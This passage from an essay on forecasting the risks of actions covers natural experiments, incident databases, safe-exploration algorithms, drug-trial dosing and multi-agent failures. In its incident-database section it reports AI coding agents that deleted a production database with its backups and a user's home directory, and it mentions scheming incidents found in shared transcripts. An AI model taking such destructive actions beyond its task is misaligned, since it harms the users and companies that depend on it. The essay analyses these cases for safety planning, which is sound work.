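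Swanson and Hernán (2014), in *Think Globally, Act Globally*, object that an average over an unknown subset of people is of doubtful use to doctors and policymakers. The objection is weaker here, because the compliers are the messages the service would have blocked. The company otherwise has no outcomes for these messages, and the outage provides some, as lenient judges did in the bail study. The company can also identify these messages by running the outage day's requests through the repaired service.

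### When the estimate is wrong

If the service tends to fail on busy days, when customers complain more anyway, the outage is not random and the comparison is confounded. Even a random outage can mislead if it affects complaints other than through the messages. Suppose each failure also slows the help desk, which adds 2 complaints per 100 cases. Then only 3 of the 5 extra complaints come from the messages, and the true effect is 3/50, or 6 points.

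This error is larger when the event has little effect on the action. If outages raised the share of messages sent from 10% to only 15%, the same 2 complaints would inflate the estimate by 2/5, or 40 points. *Labour by Design* (2022) gives an example from the American draft lottery, which Angrist used to estimate the effect of military service on later earnings. If some men with unlucky numbers left the country to avoid the draft, and this changed their careers, the lottery affected their earnings even though they didn't serve.

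The company can check whether outages affect complaints other than through bulk messages by looking at customers who have opted out of them. If these customers also complain more on outage days, something other than the messages is responsible for the increase. If they don't, another cause is less likely, though outages might still affect other customers differently.

The calculation also assumes that an outage never stops an agent from sending a message it would otherwise have sent. Suppose outages lead agents to send in an extra 55% of cases but make them hold back in 5%, perhaps because the missing approval worries them. If sending adds 10 points to the complaint rate in the 55% and 40 points in the 5%, the formula gives

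(0.55 × 10 − 0.05 × 40) / 0.50 = 7 points,

which is lower than the true effect in either group. Swanson and Hernán consider this assumption implausible in many common medical settings.

### How closely do adjusted records match experiments?

For many actions, no outage has created a natural experiment, so researchers compare cases where somebody took the action with similar cases where nobody did. They adjust for the differences they can see, as with the backup column in the deletion log. They can test this approach on questions that randomised experiments have already answered.

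In 1986, the economist Robert LaLonde tested whether statistical methods could recover an experiment's results without its control group, in a study that Imbens and Xu (2024) revisit in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*. An American programme had given job training to randomly chosen people with very poor job prospects. The experiment showed that training raised annual earnings by about $851 for women and $886 for men. LaLonde replaced the control group with people from national surveys and estimated the effects again with the statistical methods of the time. The results varied widely, and many were large and negative, wrongly implying that training reduced earnings. The comparison was difficult because the men in the surveys had earned an average of $14,000 or $19,000 in 1975, depending on the survey, against $3,000 for the men in the experiment.

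Later researchers got closer to the experimental result by using only survey members who resembled the trainees. Imbens and Xu reanalysed the data and found that several modern methods give similar answers. But these methods also tend to estimate that the training affected earnings from before it began, which is impossible. Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence that an estimate is right, since they can all miss the same confounder.

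Medical researchers have had more success. In *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, Wang and Schneeweiss (2023) imitated 32 drug trials using insurance records, matching patients on more than 100 characteristics. In one trial, a diabetes drug reduced cardiovascular events by 13%. The records suggested a reduction of 43% before adjustment and 18% after. Across the 32 trials, the correlation between the trial results and the results from records was 0.82. In one of the serious failures, a treatment for chronic lung disease lowered the rate of the measured outcome by 15% in its trial but appeared to raise it by 13% in the records.

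The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials that researchers could imitate closely using the records and 0.53 for the other 16. Wang and Schneeweiss had selected trials that seemed suitable for imitation, and only later divided them into these two groups. A broader review, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), covers 106 pairs of studies and reports a correlation of 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 closest imitations.

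Advertising is a harder test because an algorithm chooses who sees each ad. In *Close Enough?* (2022), Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer used 663 randomised experiments on Facebook. They set aside the control groups and compared users who had seen an ad with eligible users who had not, adjusting for more than 5,000 facts about each user. The table shows the median lift, the percentage by which an ad raised the rate of an outcome among the people who saw it.

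| Outcome | Randomised experiment | Double machine learning | Matching on the probability of seeing the advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page views and similar | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Adding to a shopping cart and similar | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Purchases and similar | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Even the better method, double machine learning, differed significantly from the experiment in about three quarters of comparisons. Gordon and colleagues mainly blame the data. An auction decides which advertisement a user sees at a given moment. Platforms typically don't keep the details of each auction, and 5,000 facts about each user could not replace those details. Gordon and colleagues cite another study in which the researcher ran a separate bidding system, recorded every bid, and recovered the experimental result. As with the robot's log, accurate estimates depend on whether the records include the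 facts that determined each action.

### Has nature already run the trial?

Natural events are sometimes very similar to a dangerous action, and can provide evidence about its effects. Volcanic eruptions provide evidence about cooling the climate, and cosmic rays provide evidence about particle colliders. Before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva began operating, some people feared that its collisions would create microscopic black holes that could swallow the Earth, and it would have been irresponsible to run the collider to find out.

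*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) starts from an older argument that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is safe. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, hit the Earth with collision energies above 100 tera-electronvolts (TeV), while the LHC was designed for 14 TeV. These natural collisions have therefore spent billions of years producing anything the LHC could, and the Earth still exists.

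A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so a resulting black hole would travel at nearly the speed of light and might pass straight through the Earth. But the LHC's beams collide head-on, so a black hole made there might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to trap it. An electrically charged black hole would stop inside the Earth or the Sun in either case, but a neutral one might not. The Earth's survival is therefore weak evidence that neutral black holes made at the LHC would be harmless.

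Giddings and Mangano found that white dwarfs and neutron stars, the dense remains of dead stars, would stop even fast-moving black holes. The LHC could make black holes only if space had extra dimensions that strengthened gravity at short distances. If this strengthening began at less than about 20 nanometres, a trapped black hole would take longer than the solar system's natural lifetime to grow dangerously large. If it began at more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs known to be more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so they cover every distance. The argument is a backup, because standard physics predicts that such black holes would evaporate almost instantly.

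The analysis has to be repeated for each new collider. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) does this for a proposed machine with about seven times the LHC's energy.

### What if the safety argument contains a mistake?

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, reply that a risk estimate holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

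P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A),

where ¬A means that the argument is flawed. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Improving the first term then makes little difference. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, but the chance of a mistake in the reasoning is far greater than that.

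Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found such a mistake in the safety case for an earlier collider in the United States, which had by then been running for five years. The case relied partly on the Earth's survival, but people would observe that their own planet had survived even if most planets were destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the calculation and still found a very low risk. The white-dwarf argument largely avoids this problem, because astronomers on Earth would be alive to notice if distant white dwarfs were missing.

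Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for combining several arguments, so that one can fail without the others failing, but still consider the case incomplete. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the chance of a flaw in the case is 1 in 10,000, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw has to be below about 0.15%. They see no good reason to assume that it is so low, but they offer no evidence that it is higher, and this number matters most. Their formula is a good reason to seek independent arguments, but it does not give a reliable estimate of the risk.

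### Outages, staggered releases and incident databases

For AI agents, the nearest equivalents are failures and changes in the systems that companies already use. An outage of an approval service is one example, and a staggered release, in which some customers get a new version before others, is another. Suppose that, after the early customers get a new agent, their data-loss incidents rise from 4 to 9 per 1,000 customers, while those of the waiting customers rise from 4 to 6. The estimated effect of the release is

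(9 − 4) − (6 − 4) = 3 incidents per 1,000 customers.

David Card and Krueger used similar reasoning to study a minimum-wage rise in New Jersey, with neighbouring Pennsylvania as the comparison.

The estimate assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. This is more plausible if the company chose the early customers at random than if they volunteered. The estimate will be too low if the new agents also damage data that the waiting customers share. Because a new version usually changes many behaviours at once, the company learns the effect of the release but may not learn which action caused the harm.

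Incident databases collect reports of accidents from many companies. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the monitor kept by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports that an agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 misinterpreted a routine task and deleted the data of PocketOS, a rental management platform. The deletion caused a 30-hour outage for PocketOS and its customers. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent system users* includes a report, added in July 2026, that an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol deleted most of the files in a user's home directory during a cleanup.

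One such case can correct a predictor's assumptions. In the invented deletion log, deleting a table that had a backup caused harm only 1% of the time, but the engineers had never deleted the backups as well. The PocketOS accident shows that an agent can delete both the data and its backups, so the 1% does not apply to an agent with access to the backups. Other companies can now learn this without suffering the harm that PocketOS and its customers did.

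A database of accidents cannot by itself show how often they happen. Three reported deletions could come from 10,000 cleanup tasks or from 10 million. A company can still estimate relative risks by comparing accidents with a sample of ordinary tasks, as epidemiologists do in case-control studies. Suppose agents had access to the backups in 40 of 50 reported deletion accidents but in only 200 of 1,000 ordinary tasks. Access would then appear to multiply the odds of an accident by

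(40/10) / (200/800) = 16.

But victims who lose their backups are probably more likely to report the accident. If they report 80% of their accidents and other victims report 10%, the true figure is only 2.

### Accidents that never reach the records

Collections of real incidents are selective. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the AI evaluator METR, includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's own reports on its models, 3 from an OpenAI blog post and 2 that companies shared anonymously. METR warns that there may be much more severe incidents that companies did not disclose or notice. A developer that publishes more will also appear to have more accidents.

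The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched more than 180,000 AI transcripts that people had shared on X. It found 698 incidents related to scheming, and the number rose 4.9-fold in six months, according to OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026*. People tend to share surprising conversations, so the 0.4% rate in this sample can't be assumed to hold for all conversations. Some of the rise may come from more people using agents and posting about them.

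Automatic labelling adds another kind of error. The OECD's *AI Agents Cause Digital Harm Through Blind Goal Pursuit* (2026) describes a research finding that desktop agents often take harmful actions, such as deleting databases. The monitor's AI-generated explanation classifies this finding as an event in which AI systems directly caused harm. A predictor that counted entries would therefore include the study as an accident.

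The worst accidents may leave no record. Suppose 1,000 companies try the same risky action. It ruins 100 of them, which close without reporting anything, and 9 of the other 900 report a minor loss. A survey of the surviving companies would show a 1% rate of harm and no severe cases. The true rate is 10.9%, and most of the harm is severe. Tegmark and Bostrom's objection to the collider argument concerns the extreme case, in which nobody is left to do the survey.

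Even complete records would cover only actions that people have already taken, or natural events that resemble the proposed action. The LHC's designers were fortunate that cosmic rays had been producing more energetic collisions for billions of years. A company that wants to let agents reprogram a power grid's controls has no such precedent, and it will learn little from reports of deleted databases about how the grid would respond.

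## Can people approve small real trials that are safe enough?

A company that wants AI agents to reprogram a power grid's controls could begin with one substation at night, while engineers stand by to restore the old settings. This would be a probe, a small real trial that people approve to learn about a larger action. Unlike an accident report from another company, a probe provides evidence about the system the agents would change. But it can do real damage, so someone has to judge beforehand that it is safe enough. A learner can avoid some trials by asking someone who already knows what to do.

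### Asking a mentor

Mentee, the agent that did better than the asymptotically optimal agents in the grid of traps, leaves all its exploration to a mentor. At each step, it estimates how much it would learn about the environment and the mentor's policy if the mentor took over for a while. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it takes the action with the highest expected reward.

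Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee's probability of asking falls to zero and that it eventually performs at least as well as its mentor. The asking fades because Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it cannot go on expecting to learn a lot forever. In the grid experiment, the mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee asked on about 7% of steps and earned more reward than the mentor. However, only its exploration is safe. When Mentee acts on its own, it may generalise badly from what it has seen and walk into a trap.

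*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proves a guarantee that counts every loss from the start, but for a much simpler world with finitely many states, actions and hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes both the environment and the mentor's behaviour. Kosoy assumes that the mentor never enters a trap and always has some small chance of taking the best action. At intervals, the learner draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether any hypothesis it still considers plausible implies that the mentor would never take that action. If so, it lets the mentor act instead.

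If we ignore constants, the learner with a horizon of roughly a million steps makes about 32 requests and loses as much reward as it could earn in 31,600 steps. But the constants can be large. With 100 times as many hypotheses, the bound on the number of requests is at least 1,000 times higher.

Real situations rarely repeat exactly, so a learner has to apply an answer from one situation to others. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that this can't be done safely in general. If the share of steps on which the learner asks a mentor for help shrinks to zero, the probability of catastrophe approaches 1 in the worst case, even if the mentor never causes one.

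In their proof, each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and the range is divided into many short sections. One of two actions is safe throughout a section, while the other carries a tiny risk. The safe action in one section reveals nothing about the safe action in the next. Suppose there are a million steps and 10,000 sections, and the learner asks 1,000 times. At least 9,000 sections never get a question, so the learner has to guess on about 900,000 steps and is wrong on about half of them. If a wrong action causes a catastrophe once in 40,000 times on average, the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is

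(1 − 1/40,000)^450,000 ≈ 0.001%.

Two assumptions together make safe learning possible. The first is local generalisation, which means that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar situation. Let μ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe when taking action a in situation s, and let π(s) be the mentor's action there. Then, for some constant L and any two situations s and s′,

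|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L × distance(s, s′).

The other assumption is that the mentor's policy is learnable, meaning it comes from a family of policies simple enough to learn from examples when mistakes are harmless. A rule such as "delete a table only if its backup is less than a certain number of hours old" is learnable under mild conditions, because only the cut-off is unknown. The example with 10,000 sections satisfies local generalisation, but the mentor's policy can change in every section, so the policy is too complex to learn from 1,000 answers. Plaut and colleagues also show that learnability is not enough without local generalisation.

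Under both assumptions, the learner mostly imitates the mentor. It asks for help when the current situation is too far from every earlier one where the mentor took the action the learner is considering. As the number of steps grows, its rate of asking approaches zero, and so does its extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor's.

In their later paper, Plaut and colleagues extend the guarantee to reward. They measure regret, which is how much less reward the learner earns than the mentor would have earned from the same start. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, then over T steps both the total regret and the number of questions grow no faster than

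T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

leaving out constants and logarithms. Average regret per step and the rate of asking therefore shrink to zero, but the rate depends heavily on n.

| Numbers needed to describe a situation (n) | Exponent | Questions in a million steps | Steps until the rate of asking is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | about 31,600 (3%) | 10,000 |
| 3 | 7/8 | about 178,000 (18%) | 100 million |
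| 10 | 21/22 | about 534,000 (53%) | 10²² |

A database migration probably takes more than ten numbers to describe. Even at n = 10, the regret bound gives no useful guarantee after a million steps, because its logarithmic factor of about 14 raises it above the total reward available. These are worst-case limits, so a learner might ask much less often in practice. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a set of past decisions could help considerably. Their method also requires measuring exactly how unfamiliar each situation is, which nobody can yet do reliably.

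A more basic limitation for plan vetting is that mentors show which action to take, but not what the dangerous action would have done. Kosoy's learner can infer that an action might be a trap because the mentor avoids it, but a predictor can't learn from this whether the action would destroy an hour's work or the whole database. If a mentor backs up every table before deleting it, even a thousand demonstrations will add no examples of deletions without a backup to the log.

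### Working outwards from a safe point

To learn what an untried action does, somebody has to try something close to it. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) gives an algorithm for this called SafeOpt, which starts from settings that people already know to be safe and gradually expands that set. One of the paper's examples is choosing patterns of electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a bad pattern could be painful.

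Let f(x) be the measured result of setting x, which must never fall below a threshold h. SafeOpt assumes that f is smooth, in the sense that it cannot change by more than L per unit of distance. It also models f with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts the result at every setting and gives a range of uncertainty. If ℓ(x) is the bottom of that range at a safe setting x, then another setting x′ counts as safe when

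ℓ(x) − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h.

SafeOpt picks out the safe settings that might be the best and those that, if tried, might show that more settings are safe. It tries whichever of these has the most uncertain outcome, updates the model, recalculates the safe set and repeats. If the assumptions hold, with high probability every trial is safe and SafeOpt finds a setting close to the best one it can safely reach.

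The plan to heat the chemical reactor from 350 to 370 kelvin illustrates how the safe set grows. Suppose the pressure at 350 kelvin is 10 bar below the reactor's limit, and the operators want to keep a margin of at least 2 bar. They can measure the margin to within 0.5 bar, and they believe it cannot shrink by more than 1 bar per kelvin. They therefore have 10 − 0.5 − 2 = 7.5 bar to spare, so they can safely go up by 7.5 kelvin from 350. If the margin actually shrinks by 0.3 bar per kelvin, the trials might go as follows.

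| Temperature tried (kelvin) | Measured margin (bar) | Highest temperature now considered safe |
|---|---|---|
| 350 (already known) | 10.0 | 357.5 |
| 357 | 7.9 | 362.4 |
| 362 | 6.4 | 365.9 |
| 365 | 5.5 | 368.0 |
| 368 | 4.6 | 370.1 |

After four new trials, the operators can run the reactor at 370 kelvin. But suppose a second reaction starts at 366 kelvin, and above that the margin shrinks by 3 bar per kelvin. The first three trials would give the same results, and the rule would still allow 368 kelvin, where the pressure would exceed the limit by 0.8 bar. The operators need a value of L that also holds at temperatures they have never tried.

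SafeOpt also cannot reach a safe region that lies beyond a dangerous one. Suppose the reactor is dangerous between 360 and 366 kelvin but safe at 370. If the rule allowed a jump from 357 to 370, it would also allow every temperature in between, because those are closer to 357. With a correct L, it therefore never allows the jump. In an example from *BOATS* (2024), a paper on controlling unstable interactions between heat and sound, the safe settings run from 0.5 to 9 and from 12.5 to 15, and the best is 14. SafeOpt never finds it when it starts in the lower region. With more than one setting to adjust, SafeOpt can sometimes go around a dangerous region, but only if a safe path exists.

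Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on recorded data, including muscle responses to 126 stimulation patterns in rats with spinal cord injuries. It explored a large share of the patterns it could reach safely, while an ordinary optimiser soon chose an unsafe one. But the researchers had fitted SafeOpt's model to those rats' responses, so the test gives little evidence of how it would perform with a poorly known system.

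Choosing the smoothness limits is also hard in practice. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, note that most SafeOpt programs replace the uncertainty ranges required by the theory with a rule of thumb, which removes the guarantee. The correct ranges depend on a limit on the function's overall complexity, which engineers usually don't know enough to set reliably. In simulations, wrong limits led to unsafe trials. Fiedler and colleagues propose basing safety only on L and a limit on measurement error, since engineers can sometimes derive L from physics or a detailed simulation. But if L comes from a simulation, any mechanism missing from the simulator could make the real trials unsafe.

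*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that L is about as hard to estimate as the complexity limit. The paper estimates the complexity limit from the trials and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe under its assumptions. Some assumptions are unavoidable, because measurements below 365 kelvin cannot by themselves rule out a sudden change at 366 kelvin.

For many software plans, it isn't clear what counts as a small step, since changing one line of a migration can completely change its effects. Companies can more easily vary the scale of an action, such as how many customers it affects.

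### The TGN1412 drug trial

Drug developers reason similarly when they first test a drug on people. They start with a dose they expect to be harmless and increase it in steps if the volunteers stay well. On 13 March 2006, six healthy men in London received TGN1412, an antibody for treating leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. It was designed to strongly activate T cells, a type of immune cell. *Living in LALA land?*, a review of antibody engineering, reports that the drug caused a life-threatening cytokine storm, a flood of inflammatory signals from the immune system. Some of the men suffered permanent injury.

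The dose was 1/500 of the level that had caused no observed harm in monkeys, according to *Beyond Body Weight*, a review of methods for choosing human doses. In SafeOpt's terms, the starting point was unsafe, so planning later increases carefully could not help. The drug's target, a molecule called CD28, is distributed differently on human and monkey T cells, so the drug had a very different effect in humans. A safety factor of 500 allows for humans being more sensitive than monkeys, but it gives little protection if humans react in a way that monkeys do not.

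*TGN1412*, an account of the drug's development, reports that the monkeys had released low levels of cytokines, which should have made the researchers more cautious. It also concludes that the researchers had done too few tests on human cells. Such tests are harmless to the volunteers and would have directly addressed the difference between species.

An expert group led by Gordon Duff investigated the trial, and the European Medicines Agency changed its guideline for high-risk biological drugs. Developers now base the first dose on the lowest dose they expect to have any effect in humans (the minimum anticipated biological effect level), instead of the highest dose that had seemed harmless in animals. The guideline also calls for tests on human tissue and for sentinel dosing, in which one volunteer receives the drug before the others. If the London researchers had waited to see how the first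 man reacted, they might have injured one person instead of six.

The newer method still depends on a forecast. *Immunocytokines in cancer*, a paper on drugs that deliver cytokines to tumours, recommends the method because their effects can rise steeply with dose, at levels where standard animal tests predict no harm. Developers therefore estimate the first dose from tests on human cells and models of how the drug binds to its target. If those models leave out something important, the first dose could again be too high.

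In a 1993 trial of the antiviral drug fialuridine, five people died and two needed liver transplants. Tests on several animal species had not revealed the danger, because the drug reached the DNA of mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, through a transporter specific to humans. Testing more animals of the same species would not have revealed this mechanism.

### Gradual software releases

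Staggered releases can also serve as probes, if companies extend a new version to more customers only when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose a company has 100,000 customers, and a new agent would cause 1 in 1,000 of them to lose data. The company first gives the agent to 1,000 customers, then to 10,000, and then to everyone. It stops after any stage in which a customer loses data.

The first stage harms one customer on average and has about a 37% chance of harming nobody. If it harms nobody, the second stage adds 9,000 customers and will almost certainly reveal the problem. On average, the company harms about 4 customers, compared with 100 if it released the agent to everyone at once.

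A first stage without losses is only weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, no losses among 1,000 customers is still consistent with a loss rate of 0.3%, which would mean 300 losses among all the customers. The company therefore needs the second stage before it can be confident.

The calculation also assumes that the agent can harm only the customers who have it. If it has permission to delete a database that all customers share, the first stage puts 100,000 customers at risk instead of 1,000. Before approving the release, the company should check the agent's permissions as well as the number of customers.

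### Who can approve a probe?

Whoever approves a probe has to forecast its risk, but the company is running the probe because its predictor cannot forecast the full plan well. The predictor's forecast for the probe would rest on the same inadequate data, so the approver needs some other reason to believe that the probe is safe.

Someone who is good at a task is not necessarily good at approving other people's plans for it. Cohen and colleagues point out that mentors may avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions only because these are complex and unfamiliar, and may not recognise them as dangerous. For example, an engineer's record of writing 1,000 safe migrations is good evidence that the next one they write will be safe, but it does not show how often they would spot the fault in a strange migration written by an AI.

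Cohen and colleagues agree that a veto is better than their own design if mentors can reliably recognise risky actions, because a veto interferes less with an agent that is otherwise doing well. But a company that hires an engineer to demonstrate safe actions should separately test whether the engineer can also recognise risky ones, for instance by having them review migrations whose effects the company has already observed in a sandbox.

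The approver's task is also easier than the predictor's in one respect, because the predictor has to forecast what the full plan will do, while the approver only needs to know that the probe cannot do too much harm. A company can design probes to make this easier to show.

### Trials that people can reverse

An engineer can rename a table for a week instead of deleting it. Any service that depends on the table will fail, and the engineer can restore the name as soon as one does. The company learns about the dependency without losing the data. The approver needs to know only that the engineer will notice a failure in time and that restoring the name will work, not which services will fail. The engineer can test the restoration beforehand on an empty table.

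Robots can use a similar method. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) extends SafeOpt with a backup controller that takes over if a trial is about to go wrong. The robot first runs trials it considers safe to learn which states the backup can rescue it from. It can then try settings that might be unsafe, because the backup will interrupt the trial before the robot leaves those states. This lets it find safe regions separate from the one where it started, which SafeOpt cannot do. Baumann and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the method eventually finds the best safe setting, and demonstrate it on a real pendulum attached to a rotating arm.

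The method is suitable only if the danger develops slowly enough to interrupt and the backup works. It may suit a reactor that heats up over several minutes, but not one that can explode within a second. In the TGN1412 trial, stopping the infusion could not remove the antibody the volunteers had already received.

Undoing an action may also not undo its consequences. If the hidden table holds bank details, salaries may go unpaid before the engineer restores it, and some employees may miss a rent payment. Requiring reversibility can also leave a learner with nothing to try. Sui and colleagues note that methods allowing only recoverable behaviour, such as Moldovan and Abbeel's, sometimes find no acceptable policy.

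### Trials with little to lose

If a probe is irreversible, the company can limit the possible loss. For example, it could delete 20 tables without a backup, each of which would cost at most $500 to rebuild. Even if every deletion caused harm, rebuilding would cost at most $10,000. The approver can work out this limit without knowing the harm rate.

The approver does need to know that $500 covers all the damage. A table that is cheap to rebuild might hold the settings for a payment system, and losing those would cost much more than the rebuild. Separate permissions and databases protect better than an estimate of the table's value, because they limit the damage even if the estimate is wrong.

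Low-value tables may also have fewer services depending on them than the tables in the real plan, so the company would have to reweight the results, as it would with sandbox results. But if all the most important tables are too valuable to risk, the company can't use probes to learn about them directly.

### Choosing trials by information and risk

Some probes teach more than others for the same risk. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* proposes choosing the most informative setting among those that are probably safe. A company could go further and compare probes by

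expected information / expected harm.

Expected information measures how much a probe's result should reduce uncertainty. It is 1 bit if the result would settle a question with two equally likely answers, and 0 if it would reveal nothing.

Suppose the company still cannot tell whether the harm rate for deletions without a backup is 40% or 1%, and considers the two equally likely. It can delete a table and risk losing $10,000, or hide the table for a day and risk a $100 disruption. A day is too short to reveal every problem, so hiding the table would cause a visible failure in only 30% of cases if the harm rate is 40%, and in 1% of cases if it is 1%.

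| Probe | Chance of harm | Expected cost | Expected information | Information per $1,000 of expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one table | 20.5% | $2,050 | 0.21 bits | 0.1 bits |
| Hide one table for a day | 15.5% | $15.50 | 0.14 bits | 9.1 bits |

The company would learn about one and a half times as much from deleting the table as from hiding it, but hiding it provides roughly 90 times as much information per dollar of expected harm. The company could hide several tables before it considers deleting one.

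Both parts of the ratio depend on the explanations the company has thought of. Suppose hiding a table triggers an automatic cleanup that deletes every table linked to it. Neither explanation includes this, so the company would greatly underestimate the harm its preferred probe could do. The ratio can also favour a very informative probe with a small chance of disaster. The company should therefore rule out any probe whose worst outcome it could not accept, and use the ratio only to choose among the rest.

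Before testing the new controls on the power grid, engineers might use circuit breakers to keep any failure within one district and arrange backup power for its hospital. They would still have to check that the agents under test cannot operate those breakers.

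## Which effects cannot be learned before the first full deployment?

In the power-grid trial, circuit breakers stop failures from spreading to the rest of the grid, so the engineers cannot learn whether agents in control of the whole grid could black all of it out. Other effects appear only when many agents act at once, after people have adapted, or years later, and some outcomes can happen only once. In each of these cases, some of the four substitutes fail, but partial evidence is usually still available.

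### Effects that start above a threshold

Suppose agents run a share f of the grid's substations. When one of these fails, the agents running its neighbours react badly, so that each failure directly causes 1.6 × f more on average. Those failures cause others in turn. As long as 1.6 × f is below 1, a single failure leads on average to a total of

1 / (1 − 1.6 × f)

failures, including the first.

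| Share of substations run by agents | Failures directly caused by each failure | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 1.5 |
| 30% | 0.48 | 1.9 |
| 60% | 0.96 | 25 |
| 100% | 1.6 | limited only by the size of the grid |

Above 62.5% coverage, one failure can spread across the whole grid. A company that expanded from 10% to 30% and drew a straight line through the failure totals would expect only about 4.5 failures at full coverage.

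Small trials fail here because they stay below the threshold, and a sandbox with ten substations is too small for a long chain of failures. But the engineers could have predicted the threshold by counting how many further failures each failure directly caused. That number rises linearly and reaches 1 at 62.5%, and a simulator could calculate the rest. Records of past blackouts might suggest what to count, though blackouts under human control may have spread differently.

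### Many agents at once

Testers who study agents one at a time can miss what a group will do. In one experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents saw the same record, and each agent chose where to send a request. In some groups, all nine agents also saw the same number in their instructions, while in others each saw a different number. Both arrangements used the same 24 versions of the instructions, nine times each.

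The model Sol sent 160 of its 216 requests to option A when the agents in a group shared a number and 158 when their numbers differed, so a tester who looked only at individual choices would have seen almost no difference. But groups with a shared number completed an average of 5.1 jobs, compared with 7.25 for groups with different numbers. No group with a shared number completed all eight jobs, while nine of the others did. Agents with identical instructions probably tend to make the same choice and crowd onto one option.

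*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that act for different people but share a resource. The paper tests five models in 77 scenarios, usually with 20 runs of each arrangement per scenario. In one arrangement, a single agent served every user. In another, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message each other. The models were able to handle each request individually, so the comparison measures how well the agents coordinated.

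In one set of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, four programmers needed to merge their code before a deadline, and in a third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic. The table shows results for two Claude models, as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent for everyone | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for everyone | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
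|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

When agents shared the computing budget but could not send messages, the scores fell to 7% for Opus 5 and 2% for Sonnet 5.

A trial with small teams would have been a poor guide to how larger teams behave. With the computing budget, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 82% to 25%. The larger teams had different scenarios, which may explain some of the decline.

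The fourth set of scenarios involved group orders and bookings in which one user had a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent fulfilled the request about twice as often as a team. The agent that placed the order was sent the request in at least 94% of completed team runs, but could see it at the time of ordering in only 47% to 67%. This fault comes from the timing of messages, so a tester would not find it by testing one agent alone.

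The remedies that worked also differed by setting. An extra agent that directed the others helped with the computing budget. In the group orders, 47.4% of failed Opus 5 runs succeeded when only a lead agent could place the order, hardly more than the 45.5% that succeeded when Paliskara and colleagues reran them without changes. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised the share to 73.1%. At the clinic, stricter instructions about booking urgent patients and acting on information raised the Opus 5 teams' score to 95.3%, above the single agent's.

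These experiments used simulated settings, so testers can learn about group effects before deployment if they test whole groups. But one pass through 74 of the scenarios with Opus 5 teams processed about 3.4 billion tokens, which makes tests with thousands of agents expensive. A company also can't put its competitors' and customers' future agents in its sandbox. It may first encounter them in the live system, where nobody can appoint a lead agent for all of them.

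### Opponents who adapt

Suppose a company lets an AI agent grant refunds. A fraudster would have to put in $5,000 of work to find a way to trick the agent, and each false refund pays $50. In a trial with 1,000 customers, the fraudster could make perhaps 20 false claims, worth $1,000, and would lose money overall. After full release, the same trick might work 2,000 times and earn $100,000. Keeping the trial small limits the company's losses, but it also removes the fraudster's motive to attack.

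Sandboxes and simulations contain no real fraudsters, and the company's records describe fraud against its human staff. The company can get better evidence by offering outside testers as much as a fraudster could earn. If the testers report no tricks, the company still can't be sure that none exist, because a tester who found one might save it to use after the release.

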